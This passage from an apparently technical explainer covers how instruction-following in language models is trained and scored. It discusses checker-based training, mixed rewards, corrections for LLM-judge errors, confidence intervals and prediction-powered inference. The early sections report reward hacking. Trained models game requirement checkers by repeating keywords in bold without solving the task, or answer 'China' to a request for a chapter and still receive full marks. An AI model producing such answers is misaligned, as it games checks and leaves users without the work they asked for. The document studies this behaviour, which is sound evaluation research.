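| Tülu 3 8B, trained on checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained on the mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
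| Qwen2.5 7B base, trained on checkers | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training on checkers made Tülu much better at meeting requirements, including types it hadn't practised, but lowered its AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Its score on grade-school maths problems barely changed (84.3 to 83.2), so the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

Qwen has no earlier score to compare with its 1.1, because it started as a base model, without instruction or preference training, and couldn't take part in a chat. The low score therefore doesn't show that training on checkers ruined a good assistant. It does show that the two measures can differ widely, since the 7-billion-parameter model passed 53.7% of IFBench prompts, more than GPT-4.1, yet the judge almost never preferred its answers to the baseline's.

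Some of Tülu's drop on AlpacaEval could reflect plainer but equally useful answers, because the judge also rewards surface quality. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers dealt with the request without the added requirements. Those ratings fell too.

In one example, the trained model has to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. Its response must also contain at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The model just repeats the keywords in bold, over and over, without attempting the problem.

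Goldstein and colleagues reproduced this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. Its median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. When a prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks. Yoon and colleagues had found similar answers from released models, and these experiments show that training on checkers can cause them.

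For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on LIFT-Train, a set of tasks from the same generator as LIFT-Bench. The answers remained several hundred words long because the reward included content requirements. The length could also be partly due to the tasks asking for longer documents, but the answers didn't collapse in length even in a version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. The scores below are percentages after 180 training steps.

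| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the benchmarks it resembles. LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by almost 40 points and the IFBench score by less than one. IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points but didn't improve the score on either of the two benchmarks at the bottom, whose requirements people wrote. The changes of a point or two on those benchmarks could easily be chance, though Goldstein and colleagues treat them as evidence that LIFT-Train carries over better than IFTrain. The results better support the conclusion that a large gain on one test of instruction following may hardly carry over to another.

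### The task against the requirement

Some requirements make it harder to do the task well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text almost certainly doesn't do that, so a model has to give up some quality to comply. They removed prompts on which a model couldn't both comply and do the task well, but models still balance the two differently. Among the four models they compared, Tülu 3 70B tended to meet the requirements in the same answers that handled the request well. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the opposite tendency.

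A user might accept a slightly clumsy summary to get the alphabetical pattern, but probably not a list of unrelated words. To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues proposed the mixed reward. When the checkers' reward V is positive, the mixed reward F adds a bonus or subtracts a penalty, depending on the score S that a general reward model gives the answer:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

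F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. If the prompt has one requirement and meeting it earns V = 1, an answer that complies gets 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. An answer that doesn't comply gets 0, however well written it is.

If two requirements are worth 1 each, an answer that meets only one but scores above 7 for writing quality gets 2, while an answer that meets both but scores lower for quality gets 1.5. Good writing can make up for a missed requirement. Giving the bonus for good writing only to answers that meet every requirement would prevent this.

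The mixed reward restored most of Tülu's AlpacaEval score but shrank the improvement on IFBench from about 19 points to 4.5, and on IFEval from about 11 points to 5. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the instruction-following scores as "slightly lower", which understates the drop on IFBench. Goldstein and colleagues also object that a general reward model rates overall quality without checking whether the answer did the task, so they put content requirements into the reward instead. Their method avoided the very short answers but hardly improved the IFBench score.

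## Turning verdicts into a score that can be reported

When a judge passes 86% of a model's answers, it passes some non-compliant answers and fails some compliant ones. The two errors rarely cancel out, so the true pass rate usually differs from 86%.

### How judge errors move a score

A judge's sensitivity is the share of compliant answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of non-compliant answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers really comply, then on average

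observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to model judges. One of its examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. This judge would give a model that complies 30% of the time a score of 48%, and one that complies 90% of the time a score of 84%. It overstates pass rates below 75% and understates those above, because a stronger model produces fewer failures for it to wrongly pass and more compliant answers for it to wrongly reject.

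The true gap between those two models is 60 points, but the observed gap is 36. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.6 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The instruction effect shrinks by the same factor when a judge grades both the test answers and the default answers, so dividing the observed effect by J corrects for the judge's errors.

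### Equal scores for unequal models

A judge that treats every model alike makes gaps smaller but keeps the ranking. A judge that is more lenient with polished failures can hide a difference completely, as in this invented case:

| | Plain model | Polished model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 86% | 86% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.46/0.55 = 83.6% | 0.26/0.35 = 74.3% |

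The plain model follows its instructions about nine points more often, although the judge gave both models the same score.

Correcting for a judge's errors can raise the polished model's score even when the judge is lenient towards polish. Suppose the judge's sensitivity on the polished model's answers is 0.88 instead of 0.95, perhaps because it sometimes overlooks a required detail in a long, heavily formatted text. The corrected rate is then 0.26/0.28 = 92.9%, which puts the polished model nine points ahead. Most answers comply at pass rates this high, so a small drop in sensitivity can outweigh a large drop in specificity. A tester has to calculate the direction of the error from both error rates, measured on each model's own answers.

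Correcting every model's score with a single sensitivity and specificity, estimated from the models' pooled answers, can be worse than making no correction. In the earlier example of judge A, two models that each met 60% of their requirements scored 73% and 49%. Averaged over polished and plain answers, the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.75. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 80% and 40%, which widens the false gap from 24 points to 40. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that model gives 60% for both.

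Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the true answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a researcher would have confidently picked the wrong model. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates avoided the false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the formula divides by J, which was small for Gemma.

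These verdicts were on whether answers to knowledge questions were correct, and a judge may do better at checking requirements. The same arithmetic applies to compliance, though, and a judge with a J of 0.09 can't support a comparison on any task.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge gives a score that depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. For a pass rate p on n independent prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

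p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

A pass rate of 50% on 300 prompts has a 95% margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. For a pass rate of 85% on 541 prompts, the size of IFEval, the margin is about 3 points.

More verdicts make the interval narrower, but if the judge is biased, it narrows around the wrong value. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that the ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's errors cancel out. Intervals around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Those intervals also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which were estimated from 200 labelled answers.

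High agreement between a judge and people doesn't remove the problem, because the judge can still make its few errors mostly in one model's favour. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores. In his simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when many of the usual agreement measures were "almost perfect".

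When two models answer the same prompts, a tester should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that out of 500 prompts, model A passes 425 and model B passes 440. If the tester treats these as separate samples, B leads by 3 points, plus or minus 4.2, so the interval includes zero. But if both models pass the same 415 prompts and both fail the same 50, they differ on 35, of which B passes 25 and A passes 10. The interval calculated from those differences is plus or minus 2.3 points, which excludes zero, so B is probably better. Pairing helps because a very hard or very easy prompt affects both models equally.

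Verdicts on several requirements in one answer aren't independent, so they carry less information than the same number of verdicts on separate prompts. If each prompt has k requirements and two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)r

If a model meets 80% of the requirements across 100 prompts with five requirements each, treating the 500 verdicts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 points either way. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be 5.2 points either way. GPT-4's failures on FollowBench fell mostly on the same answers, so this correlation can be substantial.

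The bootstrap handles this without a separate estimate of r. A program draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines the method with the correction for judge error. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of labels, and recalculated the corrected rate. A compliance test would resample prompts instead of papers. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items because they were often miscalibrated at that size in his simulations.

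### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

People have to label some answers to measure a judge's errors, so a tester could skip the judge and report the pass rate among the labelled answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to get more out of the labels. People label a random sample of a model's answers, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

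judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

In an invented example, human graders pass 80% of 200 answers and the judge passes 88% of the same answers, so the judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 86% of 5,000 further answers, the corrected estimate of their pass rate is 86% − 8% = 78%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan and Gladen's correction and with a later refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

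people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 80% + 0.5 × (86% − 88%) = 79%. The tester chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For a poor judge, this λ is close to 0.

The choice of method matters a lot in the case of the plain and polished models. Suppose people label 200 random answers from each model and the judge grades an unlimited number. The usual large-sample formulas give these 95% intervals for the true difference of 9.3 points:

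| Method | Interval, either way |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 7.9 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 14.2 points |
| PPI++ | 6.8 points |

Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse than using human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, ignoring how many of the labelled answers complied, and then divides the remaining uncertainty by a small J. PPI++ does slightly better than human labels alone.

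The benefit of PPI++ depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited judge verdicts, m human labels give about as precise an estimate as m/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge. In this case ρ² is 0.34 for the plain model and 0.19 for the polished one, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 305 and 248. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. His software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

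In practice, adding a judge model's verdicts to human labels can help very little. Chen and colleagues estimated how often users of Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's correction. But the labelled votes alone, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. The judges apparently added nothing, which isn't surprising given that J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

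Judges have trouble predicting people's overall preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices in only 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and using the judge's verdicts only there. Judges should do better on specific requirements, since a good judge can check many of them against the text.

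Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when Rogan and Gladen's correction beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it grades an unlimited number of answers, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to do better. When both are 0.90, the correction does better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

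They still prefer the older correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it works when the labelled answers have a different pass rate from the answers under test. It can therefore use a judge test set in which testers deliberately made half the answers non-compliant, provided the judge errs as often on those answers as on ordinary ones. That assumption fails if the test set has longer or more polished answers than the model writes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the scores.

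For comparing models, it is usually better to label a random sample of each model's answers and use PPI++. The comparison needs labels for each model anyway, and PPI++ never divides by J. In Fiedler's biology example, with Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The direction was right, but the interval started at 5.9 points, just above the true difference of 4.8. Testers must also choose the sample before seeing any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume this, and that testers need special versions if they use earlier verdicts to choose what to label.

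### What to publish

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% included any statistics. A score for instruction following needs an interval and a statement of what the interval covers, such as the choice of prompts, the labels used to measure the judge, or repeated runs. Readers also need:

- **Compliance and quality as separate scores.** Zhou and Shbita describe a test of diagrams written in code, where changing the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for logic from 67.71 to 80.58 while its combined score fell. A reader who saw only the combined score would have missed the improvement. The two scores should come from separate calls to the judge, so that one general impression is less likely to determine both.
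- **The default-answer baseline,** graded by the same judge or code as the main score.
- **The judge's exact version and prompt,** including its settings and the number of requirements per call, since each of these can change the score.
- **The judge's accuracy on failures and on compliant answers,** separately for each model, with the number of labels behind each figure. If a judge catches 80% of 65 failures, its specificity is still uncertain by about 10 points either way.
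- **Raw and corrected scores,** with the name of the correction and whether the models shared one set of error rates. Fiedler recommends also publishing the difference in J between the models. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, a shared correction isn't defensible.
- **Results by requirement type, with counts.** In MCJudgeBench, Lee, Koh and colleagues sort requirements into eight types, from 190 on required components to 25 on vocabulary. At a pass rate of 80%, the interval is about 6 points either way for the largest group and 16 for the smallest.

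Publishing the individual verdicts lets other people compare a new model with an old one prompt by prompt, or redo the correction when better labels are available. A ranking alone doesn't allow this and can make the evidence look firmer than it is. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Feuer and colleagues found that converting the judges' verdicts into Elo-style ratings produced an almost perfectly stable ranking, even though the judges' own criteria left much of the variation in those verdicts unexplained.
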